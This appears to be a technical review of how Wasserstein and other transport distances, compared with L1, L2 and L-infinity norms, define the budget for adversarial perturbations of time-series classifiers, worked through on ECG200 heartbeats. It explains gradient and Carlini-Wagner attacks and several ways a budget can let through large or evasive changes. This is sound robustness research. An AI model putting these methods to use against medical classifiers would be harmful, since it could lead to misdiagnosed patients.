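# Wasserstein and other distribution-based distances for perturbing time series, compared with L1 and L2

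## Changing a time series and measuring the change

A time series is a list of measurements in the order they were taken, such as hourly temperatures, share prices or the voltage between two points on a patient's chest. A univariate series has one number for each moment and can be written as x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). A classifier is a program that assigns a series to one of several classes. People use classifiers to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), detect electricity theft from meter data and distinguish kinds of coffee bean. Many classifiers are now neural networks. As with neural networks for images, a small alteration chosen with knowledge of the network can change the assigned class while the altered series still looks to a person like the original.

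Most research on this weakness defines a "small" change as one that keeps a chosen distance between the original and altered series below a limit. For images, researchers settled on distances that compare two inputs position by position. For time series, several researchers prefer other distances, chiefly the Wasserstein distance, which treats each series as a distribution of mass and measures how much mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. They argue that it better matches how similar two series look to people.

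The running example is a single heartbeat, recorded as 96 voltages, which a classifier labels as either normal or a myocardial infarction (a heart attack). The voltages are standardised by subtracting the heartbeat's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a change of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Perturbation, budget and ball

The perturbation δ = x′ − x is the sample-by-sample difference between the altered series x′ and the original x. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input altered so that a model misclassifies it while the change is meant to go unnoticed. Running the model is enough to check for misclassification, but people have to judge whether the change is noticeable, and a search that tries thousands of candidates cannot show each one to an expert such as a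 cardiologist. Researchers therefore replace human judgment with a distance d and a budget ε, the largest distance from the original that they allow. The series within the budget form a ball around x, {x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε}, and the attack may use any series in it.

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that the model misclassifies. It means little unless reported with the limit on the size of the change, since an attacker with no limit could substitute another patient's heartbeat and succeed every time. The rate also depends on whether it includes inputs the model misclassified before the attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that when a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attack free to pick the easiest wrong label needs no change on the other 20%. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples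 on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou, 2023), the four attacked networks were between 83% and 92% accurate on heartbeats like the one above, so a success rate that includes their initial errors starts at 8% to 17% before the attack changes anything.

### Three norms that rank the same changes differently

The standard distances are norms of the perturbation:

- L1 = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|, the total change;
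- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the Euclidean distance;
- L∞ (L-infinity) = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|.

The L1, L2 and L∞ norms are pointwise, so they compare two curves only at the same time step. An L∞ ball of radius ε contains every curve that stays inside a band of height 2ε centered on the original curve.

A spread-out perturbation of a four-sample series might raise every sample by 0.5, while a concentrated one might raise only one sample, by 1.

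| Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L∞ | L1/n | L2/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Concentrated (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The spread-out change is twice as large as the concentrated one under L1, the same size under L2, and half as large under L∞. An L1 budget of 1 allows only the concentrated change, and an L∞ budget of 0.5 allows only the spread-out one. The meaning of "a small perturbation" therefore depends on which of these three norms is used, even before any newer distance is considered.

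The last two columns hold per-point forms, which average over the n samples because L1 and L2 grow with length. Raising all 96 samples of the heartbeat by 0.1 gives an L1 of 9.6, and doing the same to a heartbeat of 140 samples gives 14, though the two changes look alike on a plot. The per-point forms give 0.1 in both cases. Szegedy and colleagues reported L2/√n for their images. However, averaging can hide how concentrated a change is. A spike of one standard deviation at a single sample out of 96 has an L2/√n of 0.102, nearly the same as raising the whole heartbeat by 0.1, although a plot would show a narrow spike in the first case and a slight lift of the whole line in the second.

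None of these formulas depends on the order or the sign of the changes. The zigzag (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) therefore has the same score as the level shift (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) on every measure in the table.

### Two ways to search

Projected gradient descent searches for the most damaging series inside a fixed ball. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss (a score of how wrong its output is) with respect to each of the 96 samples. The sign of each entry shows whether raising or lowering that sample increases the loss. The method then moves every sample by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss and, if the result is outside the ball, brings it back in. For an L∞ ball, it does this by clipping each sample to within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.03, a sample that starts at 1.00 and keeps rising goes to 1.03, 1.06 and 1.09, then to 1.12, which is clipped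 to 1.10. Each step is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign ∇L(xᵗ, y)), where y is the true label and Π brings the series back into the ball. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted the search from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and the method became the standard test.

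The Carlini-Wagner method has no fixed ball. It looks for the nearest series that the model misclassifies, by minimising a sum of two terms:

d(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

Z stands for the network's raw class scores, before it converts them into probabilities, and t is the wrong label that the attacker wants. With the confidence setting κ at 0, f is positive until the score of class t matches the highest of the others. After that f is zero, and only the distance is left to reduce. The constant c sets how much weight f gets relative to the distance. If c is too low, the search barely changes the original, and if it is too high, the search reaches the wrong label with a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran 20 rounds of binary search for a good c, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. For images they also had to keep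 every pixel between 0 and 1. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) note in *ECGadv* that the values of a time series have no such fixed range.

How easily one can replace the distance depends on how each method uses it. Projected gradient descent must be able to project the perturbed series back onto the ball of allowed changes, while the Carlini-Wagner method includes the distance in the objective it minimizes and therefore needs a usable gradient.

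### From pixels to heartbeats

Norm budgets come from image research. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justified them by noting that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the range. A perturbation smaller than this at every pixel, which is a limit on its L∞ norm, ought to make no difference to a classifier. The paper also showed why such a perturbation can still matter. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn, which grows with n while the L∞ norm stays at ε. With 96 samples, weights around 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the output moves by 4.8.

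Their own experiments already used a looser justification. On handwritten digits they allowed a change of 0.25, a quarter of the range, reasoning that the pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the digits without difficulty. This argument is about legibility, and readers can easily see a change of that size. Carlini and Wagner, who described L∞ as a "maximum budget" for each pixel, conceded that no distance perfectly measures human perceptual similarity and left the search for a better one to future work. Mądry and colleagues did much the same a year later.

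Between 2019 and 2021, researchers began applying the budgets from image attacks, which limit the size of a perturbation, to time series. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019), Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method and its iterated form, which is essentially projected gradient descent. They ran both on all 85 data sets in the 2015 edition of the UCR archive, a public collection maintained by the University of California, Riverside. On average, the attacks cut a strong network's accuracy by 43.2% and 56.89%, respectively. Following the image papers, they "heuristically" set ε, the largest change allowed at any point, to 0.1. That is a tenth of the pixel range in an image but a tenth of the standard deviation in a heartbeat recording, and the argument from 8-bit storage that supports the first doesn't justify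 the second. They also found short series harder to attack, and the electricity data set, with 24 samples per series, was the second hardest. This is likely under an L∞ budget, which allows a larger total change in a longer series.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019, journal version 2021), Fazle Karim, Somshubra Majumdar and Houshang Darabi trained a second network to produce the perturbations. Harford, Karim and Darabi extended this to series with several channels in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (2020). They found weaknesses on all 18 data sets they tested, both in a neural network and in a classifier built on dynamic time warping, which stretches time locally before comparing two curves. Early work on forecasting also reused image attacks, changing only the input and the loss function, according to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series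 Forecasting* (2026).

ECG researchers had doubts about Lp norms from the start. Chen and colleagues plotted the same two lists of numbers, which lie between −1 and 1 and differ by 0.1 in a few places, as strips of grey and as curves. The difference is much easier to see in the curves. Projected gradient descent under an L∞ limit also tends to produce perturbations that jump between +ε and −ε, because the limit allows every sample to change by the full ε. On ECGs this leaves square waves that no heart produces. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) showed two clinical specialists 100 pairs of tracings, each with one genuine and one altered, and the specialists identified the altered one 95% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues later claimed more generally that Lp norms do not suit time series at all.

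Older methods remain in use. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) uses an L∞ limit to keep the perturbation "not easily detectable", and *GENADA* (2026) lists the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent as the standard baselines.

### Three sets of heartbeats

Most of the evidence on Wasserstein budgets for time series comes from three ECG data sets in the UCR archive. *TimePoint* (2025), a paper on aligning time series, lists their sizes.

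| Data set | Samples per series | Classes | Training series | Test series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 96 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| ECG5000 | 140 | 5 | 500 | 4,500 |
| ECGFiveDays | 136 | 2 | 23 | 861 |

The running example is ECG200, which has 133 normal heartbeats and 67 infarctions, according to RDocumentation's *ecg200*. The compiler of that entry could not establish the unit of time between samples. The test set has only 100 heartbeats, so each one counts for one percentage point of the success rate, and a rate near 50% has a sampling margin of about ten points either way.

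ECG5000 draws on a PhysioNet database of 15 patients with severe heart failure, but all its heartbeats come from one 20-hour recording. Each series has 140 samples. ScaDS's *Long Short-Term Memory models for ECG data*, a teaching notebook, describes the five classes as shapes of heartbeat, one normal and four abnormal. Wang and colleagues wrongly give the length as 160 and describe the classes as levels of heart failure, as does Wessell (2023) in *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations*, an undergraduate thesis from the same group at Emory University.

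The heartbeats in ECGFiveDays all come from one 67-year-old man, so two of the three data sets contain only one person each. The task is to tell whether a heartbeat was recorded on the first or the last day of a five-day period. Doctors don't make that diagnosis, so a human reader has no label of their own to compare with the model's.

Three data sets are also a small sample for judging a distance, when the archive has held 128 since 2018. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) shows how a selection of data sets can mislead, using a deliberately silly distance that drops the first quarter of every series and takes the Euclidean distance of the rest. On 20 hand-picked data sets, including ECG200 and ECGFiveDays, it classified better than the ordinary Euclidean distance every time. Across all 85 data sets of the 2015 edition, it won on 19 and lost or drew on 66. Wang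 and colleagues had a fair reason for their choice, which was to take the ECG category, but it leaves open whether a result on heartbeats would hold for coffee spectra or electricity meters.

A budget can allow changes that anyone would notice, as with the square waves. It can also exclude changes that nobody would notice, as an L1 budget may do when a long curve shifts up slightly. Which distance, if any, is small exactly when a person would not notice the change?

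## How a curve is turned into a distribution

The Wasserstein distance compares two distributions, each of which assigns an amount of mass to each point in a set. A heartbeat is an ordered list of 96 voltages, not a distribution, so computing the distance between two heartbeats requires first deciding what counts as mass and where it lies. That decision determines which changes to a heartbeat give a small distance.

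### The least cost of moving mass

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how workers could move piles of sand into holes with the least effort. He required all the sand at one point to go to a single destination, which is sometimes impossible, for example when one unit of mass at position 1 has to become half a unit at 0 and half a unit at 2 (Engquist and Yang, 2021, *Optimal Transport Based Seismic Inversion*). In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich allowed the mass at a point to split, and the modern definition follows his version.

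Suppose that one distribution has mass aᵢ at position uᵢ, the other has mass bⱼ at position vⱼ, and each adds up to 1. A coupling, or transport plan, is a table of numbers πᵢⱼ ≥ 0, where πᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from uᵢ to vⱼ. Row i must add up to aᵢ, because all the mass at uᵢ needs a destination, and column j must add up to bⱼ. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the cost of the cheapest coupling:

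W_p = ( min over couplings of Σ πᵢⱼ |uᵢ − vⱼ|ᵖ )^(1/p).

In the example with the split, half a unit goes one step left and half a unit one step right, so W₁ = 1.

The order p sets how heavily long moves count, because each move adds its mass times its distance raised to the power p. Suppose half a unit of mass at 0 and half at 1 must be rearranged into half at 1 and half at 2. One plan moves both halves one step. Another leaves the half at 1 in place and moves the other half two steps. For p = 1, both plans total 1. For p = 2, the first still totals 1, but the second totals 0.5 × 2² = 2. From here on, the order is 1 unless stated otherwise.

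When all the positions lie on a line, nobody has to search through couplings. Let F(t) be the share of a distribution's mass that lies at or to the left of t, its cumulative distribution function. Then

W₁ = ∫ |F₁(t) − F₂(t)| dt,

which is the area between the two cumulative curves. To see why, pick any point t. If 0.7 of the first distribution lies to the left of t and only 0.4 of the second does, then at least 0.3 must cross t, whatever the plan. A unit that travels from 2 to 5 crosses every point in between, so adding up the crossings over all t gives the total distance travelled, and no plan can cost less than the area. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) proves the formula this way, then shows that one plan reaches the bound: match the mass in order, leftmost with leftmost. No point then has mass crossing it in both directions.

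If both distributions consist of n equal masses, matching in order just means sorting. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) gives the result for any order:

W_p = ( (1/n) Σ |u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎|ᵖ )^(1/p),

with u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … and the v's sorted likewise. A computer sorts 96 numbers almost instantly, which helps an attack that has to evaluate the distance thousands of times.

### Three ways to read the same curve

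The series x = (0, 0, 1, 0) and y = (0, 1, 0, 0) are each flat except for one spike, which comes one step earlier in y. They differ by 1 at two samples, so their L1 distance is 2, and L1/n is 0.5.

The value-based Wasserstein distance ignores the times and keeps only the values. Each sample becomes a mass of 1/4 on the axis of values. Both curves consist of three zeros and a one, so the distance between them is 0. It would also be 0 between a heartbeat and the same heartbeat reversed, or with its 96 voltages shuffled. Because a true distance is 0 only between identical objects, this is a distance between distributions of values, not between curves. It cannot exceed L1/n, because pairing each sample with the one at the same time is one of the permitted transport plans. A small L1/n therefore guarantees a small value-based distance, but two curves with a value-based distance of 0 can still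 have a large L1/n.

The time-based Wasserstein distance treats the height of the curve as mass lying along the time axis. All of x's mass lies at moment 3 and all of y's at moment 2, so one unit has to move one step, and the distance is 1. The area formula gives the same result, because the running totals, (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1), differ by 1 at a single moment. If the spike in y came at moment 1 instead, the distance would be 2, while L1 would stay at 2 and L1/n at 0.5. The distance grows with the delay, which is the main appeal of transport for comparing signals. It is measured in time steps, whereas the value-based distance is in the units of the voltage, so a budget of 0.1 is not comparable between the two.

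The `wasserstein_distance` function in SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, can compute both distances. It takes two lists of positions and, optionally, two lists of weights. It returns 0 when x and y are the positions, and 1 when the positions are the time points 1 to 4 and x and y are the weights. If a paper reports "the Wasserstein distance" between two series without specifying the inputs, readers can't tell which of the two was computed.

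The graph-based transport distance keeps both coordinates. Each sample becomes a point (time, value) in the plane with a mass of 1/n, exactly as on a plot. Thorpe, Park and colleagues (2016), in *A Transportation L^p Distance for Signal Analysis*, developed this distance for comparing signals, and its usual name is the transportation Lᵖ distance. Moving a point costs its change in value plus a price λ for each step in time. (Thorpe and colleagues divide by their parameter instead of multiplying, so their λ is the reciprocal of this one.) They also show that when both curves have n equal masses, some cheapest plan never splits a point. It is then enough to search over one-to-one matchings σ:

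d_λ(x, y) = min over σ of (1/n) Σ ( λ|i − σ(i)| + |xᵢ − y_σ(i)| ).

Two plans matter for the two spikes. If every point keeps its time, two of them change their value by 1, and the average over the four points is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If the spike at moment 3 moves to the spike at moment 2, the zero at moment 2 has to move to moment 3 to fill the gap. Both points travel one step and neither changes its value, so the average is 2λ/4 = λ/2. No other plan gives a smaller average, because either each spike is matched to a zero, which adds a value change of 1 per spike, or the spikes are matched to each other and another point has to travel back. The distance is the smaller of 0.5 and λ/2.

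| Distance | What carries the mass | Where the mass lies | From x to y | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based | each sample, 1/n | on the value axis | 0 | value |
| Time-based | the height of the curve | on the time axis | 1 | time steps |
| Graph-based | each sample, 1/n | in the (time, value) plane | smaller of 0.5 and λ/2 | value |
| L1/n | no mass | no transport | 0.5 | value |

### What the price of time does

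As λ approaches 0, moving in time adds almost nothing to the distance, and the graph-based distance approaches the value-based one, which is 0 here. With a large λ, each point is matched to the point at the same time, and the distance is L1/n. Thorpe and colleagues prove both limits in general. For order 1, the graph-based distance equals L1/n exactly once λ is at least as large as the biggest jump between neighbouring samples in at least one of the two curves. Moving a point k steps along that curve can reduce the difference in value by at most k times the biggest jump, but it adds kλ, which is at least as much. The biggest jump in both x and y is 1, which is why the formula above stops growing at λ = 1. A finely sampled heartbeat has small jumps almost everywhere apart from its main spike, so over most of the curve even a modest λ prevents moving in time from reducing the distance.

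Someone who uses this distance therefore has to decide how large a voltage difference counts the same as one step of delay. *A review of the use of optimal transport distances* (2022), which deals with seismic imaging, suggests setting λ = A²/τ² for order 2, where A is a typical difference in height and τ is the longest delay one expects. The counterpart for order 1 is A/τ, so a spike of height 1 and a longest expected delay of two steps give λ = 0.5. In a four-sample series, delaying the spike by one step then gives a distance of 0.25, and delaying it by two steps gives 0.5. Any longer delay also gives 0.5, because flattening one spike and raising the other then adds less to the distance than moving the spike in time. Thorpe and colleagues likewise set λ by hand, so that movement in time and movement in value both contribute.

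One experiment used 675 recordings of 25 words of Australian sign language, each with 22 channels from sensors on the signer's gloves. A classifier that gave each recording the label of its nearest neighbour made far fewer errors with the graph-based distance of order 2 than with L2, and somewhat fewer than with dynamic time warping. On 50 artificial images with one or two bumps, some of them negative, the graph-based distance gave the right label every time, compared with 72% of the time for L2 and 86% for an ordinary Wasserstein distance, which required shifting and rescaling the images first. These results are evidence that the graph-based distance puts signals with the same meaning close together, but not about what people notice, because two recordings of one word can look plainly different on a plot.

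Crook, Cucuringu and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Linear Transportation L^p Distance for Pattern Recognition* that the graph-based distance is a Wasserstein distance between the two graphs, treated as sets of points in the plane. It is therefore symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality (going from one curve to another through a third is never shorter than going directly). Points in a plane have no left-to-right order to sort by, so the distance has no closed form and the computer has to solve an assignment problem. According to *A review of the use of optimal transport distances*, that typically takes less than a second for up to a thousand points, which is quick for one comparison but adds up in a search with 10,000 steps. Crook and colleagues needed many pairwise comparisons, so they replaced the distance with an approximation that is several orders of magnitude faster.

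### Curves that dip below zero

In the value-based and graph-based distances, every sample has a mass of 1/n, whatever its value. The time-based distance uses the sample's value as its mass, which doesn't work for a standardised heartbeat. Its mean is zero, so much of the curve lies below the axis, and a voltage of −1.5 would be a negative mass, which is not allowed because couplings have no negative entries. The curve also can't be divided by its total to get a mass of 1, since the total is 0.

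The definition also fails when the two curves have unequal areas. If a spike grows from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 2, 0), the entries of the table would have to total 1 when added by rows and 2 when added by columns, which is impossible. *Application of the Wasserstein metric to seismic signals* (2013) described both obstacles for recordings of ground motion, and Rossato, Passarin and colleagues (2026), in *Full Waveform Inversion using the Wasserstein metric*, still have to choose from a list of workarounds before they can compare ultrasound echoes. Every workaround in use changes which curves count as close, and *A review of the use of optimal transport distances* calls a mathematically consistent extension to signed curves an open question.

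The simplest method adds a constant b to both curves, so that nothing lies below zero, and divides each by its new total. For x and y the total becomes 1 + 4b, and only 1/(1 + 4b) of the mass has to move. With b = 1 the distance falls from 1 step to 0.2, and with b = 5 to about 0.05. The distance also falls as the series gets longer. With b = 1, the same two spikes in a series of 96 samples are 1/97 of a step apart. Thorpe and colleagues derive this decline in general and add that it is often unclear how large b should be, unless one knows in advance how low the signal can go. This is awkward for an attack, because b would have to be large enough to keep every series the search might try from going below zero.

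For W₁, this damage comes from the division, not the added constant. Engquist and Yang note that adding the same mass to two curves leaves W₁ unchanged. W₂ does change, because the added mass lets the plan replace a long move with shorter ones. Moving one unit from moment 4 to moment 2 costs 2² = 4. With an extra unit at every moment, the plan can move one unit from 4 to 3 and another from 3 to 2, for a cost of 1 + 1 = 2.

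Normalising can give two different heartbeats the same distribution. For a standardised heartbeat that never falls below −3, with b = 3, raising the whole curve by 0.1 and then normalising gives sample i mass (1 + xᵢ/3.1)/96. Flattening the original by about 3%, by multiplying every voltage by 3/3.1, gives each sample the same mass after normalising. The distance between the raised and flattened heartbeats is therefore 0. Engquist and Yang prove that normalisations of this type give different signals different distributions, but their proof assumes that both signals are zero at some shared moment. That assumption is natural for a recording that is silent before a wave arrives, but it fails for these two heartbeats.

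Other ways of making a curve positive distort its shape more. Exponential normalisation replaces each value v with e^(bv), then divides by the total. With b = 1, before the division, raising a peak from 2.0 to 2.1 adds 0.78 to the mass, while raising a trough from −2.0 to −1.9 adds 0.014, about 55 times less. An attacker can therefore change the troughs with much less effect on the distance. Squaring the curve or taking absolute values gives a heartbeat and its upside-down copy the same distribution, so the distance between them is 0. Engquist and Yang advise against both methods for this reason.

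### Keeping the sign

An alternative to lifting the curve is to split it into a positive part, max(f, 0), and a negative part, max(−f, 0). *Seismic Imaging and Optimal Transport* (2018) describes a version that divides each part by its own total, then compares peaks with peaks and troughs with troughs. This scaling removes differences in size, so a heartbeat with all its peaks doubled and its troughs unchanged is at distance 0 from the original. Engquist and Yang also object that the derivative jumps when a sample crosses zero. This jump would hamper the Carlini-Wagner method.

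A neater construction regroups the parts without scaling them. It adds the positive part of x to the negative part of y, adds the negative part of x to the positive part of y, and takes the ordinary distance between the two sums:

W₁( x⁺ + y⁻ , x⁻ + y⁺ ).

Both arguments are now non-negative, and they have equal mass whenever x and y have equal totals. *Misfit function for full waveform inversion based on Earth Mover's Distance* (2018) applied this construction to seismic recordings. *An Optimal Transport approach to arbitrage correction* (2025), a paper on financial stress tests, gives an equivalent formula. For a time series, the distance is the largest value of Σ φᵢδᵢ, where δ is the perturbation and φ is any list of numbers whose neighbouring entries differ by at most 1. In the two-spike example, δ = (0, 1, −1, 0), and φ = (0, 1, 0, 0) gives the maximum, which is 1 step, as before.

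The formula depends on the two curves only through δ, so the signed distance is a norm of the perturbation, just as L1 is. It measures how much mass must move, and how far, between the moments where the perturbation is positive and those where it is negative. A ball around a flat line therefore has the same shape as a ball around a heartbeat, even though a wiggle that is obvious on the flat line may be invisible on the heartbeat.

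The regrouping also makes transport a poor measure of delay. A curve might dip to −1 at one step, rise to +1 at the next, and be zero elsewhere. If it is delayed by 50 steps, the optimal plan moves one unit between the old dip and the old rise, which are one step apart, and one unit between the new pair, instead of moving the rise 50 steps. The total distance is 2, the same as for a delay of one step. This problem affects heartbeats, which have dips right next to their main spike.

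Order 1 is essential here because the regrouped distance of order 2 violates the triangle inequality, so it is not a true distance. *A Wasserstein norm for signed measures* (Piccoli, Rossi and Tournus, 2019) repeats a counterexample with three distributions. The first has one unit at position 0, the second has one unit at position 4, and the third has +1 at position 1, −1 at position 2 and +1 at position 3. The regrouped distance of order 2 from the third to each of the others is √2, about 1.41. Going from the first to the second through the third therefore gives a total of about 2.83, which is less than the direct distance of 4.

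### Paying for mass that cannot be moved

The signed construction still requires the two curves to have equal totals. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein norm removes that requirement by letting some mass go unmatched, at a price. Lellmann, Lorenz and colleagues (2014), in *Imaging with Kantorovich-Rubinstein discrepancy*, used it to remove noise from images. With a price a for each unit left unmatched and a price c for each unit moved one step, it is

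min over plans of ( a × unmatched mass + c × mass × steps ).

The norm of the change from x to y is the smaller of c, for moving the spike, and 2a, for erasing it in one place and drawing it in another. Raising the spike from 1 to 2 has norm a. Raising all 96 samples of a heartbeat by 0.1 has norm 9.6a, which is a times the L1 norm, because the change has no negative part to match with the positive part. Lellmann and colleagues prove that this holds for every perturbation with only one sign. When c is very large, the norm becomes a times L1 for all perturbations, and when a is very large, it becomes the signed Wasserstein distance. Mass moves at most 2a/c steps, and a longer delay has the same norm as erasing and redrawing. With a = 1 and c = 0.5, the limit is four steps.

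Neighbouring dips and rises cause trouble here too. *A review of the use of optimal transport distances* compared distances using a standard seismic test pulse delayed by up to 1.5 seconds in either direction. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein norm was almost constant over two wide ranges of delay, whereas the graph-based distance grew with the delay across the whole range. The test favoured the graph-based distance because its weight on time was set for delays of exactly this size, but no choice of weights would have removed the flat stretches from the norm.

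Unbalanced transport methods can create and destroy mass as well as move it. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2015) motivates them with applications that compare objects with different total masses. In *Linear Optimal Partial Transport Embedding* (2023), the penalty for moving a unit of mass is the squared distance, and the penalty for creating or destroying a unit is a fixed q. When the squared distance exceeds 2q, deleting the mass and recreating it at its destination incurs a smaller penalty than moving it, so q = 8 limits movement to four steps.

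The form of the penalty for changing mass matters as well as its size. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) contrasts a nearly constant penalty per unit, which tends to either keep a piece of mass or drop it, with one based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution departs from another), which lets mass grow and shrink smoothly everywhere. If the penalty is small enough, hardly any mass moves, and the result is close to a moment-by-moment comparison.

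Piccoli and colleagues point out that such methods still need both curves to be positive. They therefore apply the regrouping of positive and negative parts to a distance that penalizes removing mass, which gives the Kantorovich-Rubinstein norm. For signed heartbeats with unequal totals, this norm is probably the most defensible time-based option, provided the user states the penalties for moving and removing mass.

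*Signed Wasserstein Distance for Room Impulse Response Comparison* (Fabiani, Schlecht and Elvander, 2026) applies the regrouping to room impulse responses, the recordings a microphone would make after a single sharp click in a room. These consist of positive and negative spikes, one for each reflection, and their totals differ. Fabiani and colleagues scale the distributions to a total of 1 and accept that this discards absolute loudness, so a response with no negative spikes is at distance 0 from a copy twice as loud.

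Their results fit that trade-off. They used a program to estimate the dimensions of a simulated room by reducing the distance between the estimated response and the true one. The average error was 0.42 metres with the signed distance and 1.23 metres with the best of the three other measures, which compares frequency content. The spreads over ten runs were about as large as the averages, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. For the absorption of the walls, which governs how loud the reflections are, the signed distance instead gave the largest error of the four measures, 0.0115, and a sample-by-sample squared error gave the smallest, 0.0004.

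### Dividing an image by 30

Scaling each input to a total of 1 before measuring the distance lets an attacker change the input's overall size without changing the distance. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) showed this on a network trained to withstand Wasserstein attacks on handwritten digits. The paper criticises a definition of the Wasserstein ball, the set of images within a given distance of the original, that treats brightness as mass and scales each image in this way. Hu and colleagues divided every pixel by 30. Scaling to a total of 1 undid the dimming, so the distance from each original was 0 and the dimmed images lay inside a ball of any radius, yet the network misclassified 86% of the test set.

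The remedy is to keep the total mass (the sum of the pixel values) fixed. An altered image x′ must have the same sum as x, satisfy W(x, x′) ≤ ε, and keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Dimming the image is then not allowed, because it lowers the sum.

Dividing a heartbeat by 30 leaves a nearly flat line, which is an obvious change on a plot with fixed axes. A program that standardised its input again after the attack would undo it. Fixing the total prevents dimming in images, but it does not prevent this division, because a standardised heartbeat has a total of 0 both before and after. It does rule out any perturbation whose samples do not sum to 0, including raising the whole heartbeat by 0.001, which no cardiologist could see. Images of digits have no negative pixels, so the sum of their pixel values equals the sum of the absolute values. For a heartbeat, one could fix the sum of the absolute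 values instead, which would prevent the division by 30, but the mass held constant would then differ from the mass being moved.

### A ball around a heartbeat and a ball around a data set

The phrase "Wasserstein ball" has another meaning in machine learning. Distributionally robust optimisation, the subject of *Distributionally Robust Learning*, treats the whole training set as one distribution and trains a model for the worst distribution in a ball around it. In ECG200, each of the 100 training heartbeats would be a single point with a mass of 1/100, and the ball would contain other distributions over heartbeats, not other versions of one heartbeat.

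When a Wasserstein distance compares data sets of heartbeats, moving mass means replacing one heartbeat with another. How much each replacement adds to the Wasserstein distance depends on a chosen distance between heartbeats, which can be L2. A model can therefore be trained against a Wasserstein ball of data sets without using a transport distance between two curves.

For order 1, the Wasserstein budget limits the average movement over the data set, whereas a ball around a single heartbeat limits the movement of that heartbeat. With 100 heartbeats, a budget of 0.1 allows every heartbeat to move by 0.1, or one to move by 10 while the other 99 stay unchanged. A low worst-case average loss over the ball of data sets therefore does not imply that the model labels any particular heartbeat correctly after a change of 0.1.

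## Why the same change can measure 0.25 or 24

A figure in Wessell's thesis shows two similar-looking curves that are 0.25 apart by the Wasserstein distance, 24.0 by L1 and 2.45 by L2. Wessell says the L1 distance is 100 times larger than the Wasserstein distance and the L2 distance 10 times larger, and uses the curves as an example of similarity that the Wasserstein distance captures but the norms miss.

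### A heartbeat raised by a quarter

Raising every sample of a 96-sample heartbeat by 0.25 gives an L1 distance of 96 × 0.25 = 24 and an L2 distance of √(96 × 0.25²), or about 2.45. The value-based Wasserstein distance is 0.25, because each value moves up by that much.

Wessell's caption does not give the length of the curves or explain how one was made from the other, so the vertical shift is an inference, but few other changes would fit the reported distances. L1 is never more than √n times L2, so an L1 of 24.0 and an L2 of 2.45 require at least 96 samples. If 0.25 is the value-based distance, it can't exceed L1/n, so there are at most 98 samples, allowing for rounding. ECG200 has 96, and Wessell's other two data sets have 136 and 140. With 96 samples, the L1 and L2 values also imply that the changes at each point were nearly equal in size, with a standard deviation of at most 0.023.

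It is less certain that all the samples moved in the same direction, because raising those above some level by 0.25 and lowering those below it by 0.25 would give the same three distances. But that would also add a jump of 0.5 wherever the curve crosses that level, so the pair is more likely to be a heartbeat and a raised copy of it.

| Distance | In the caption | Per-point form |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, value-based | 0.25 | 0.25 (already an average) |
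| L1 | 24.0 | 0.25 |
| L2 | 2.45 | 0.25 |
| L∞ | not given | 0.25 (already per point) |

L1 adds up 96 differences of 0.25, while the value-based distance averages them, so the factor of 100 is roughly the number of samples. The factor of 10, for L2, is roughly the square root of that number. The gap disappears when all three distances are expressed per point. For a series of 1,000 samples raised by the same 0.25, the factors would be 1,000 and about 32, although the two curves would look just as similar.

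An L1 budget of 24 and an L1/n budget of 0.25 allow exactly the same altered heartbeats. But using an average instead of a sum changes the effect of a given value of c in the Carlini-Wagner objective, because dividing the distance by 96 has the same effect as multiplying c by 96. Wessell had no explanation for why the Wasserstein attack succeeded at lower values of c than the others, and a difference in units could be at least part of the reason.

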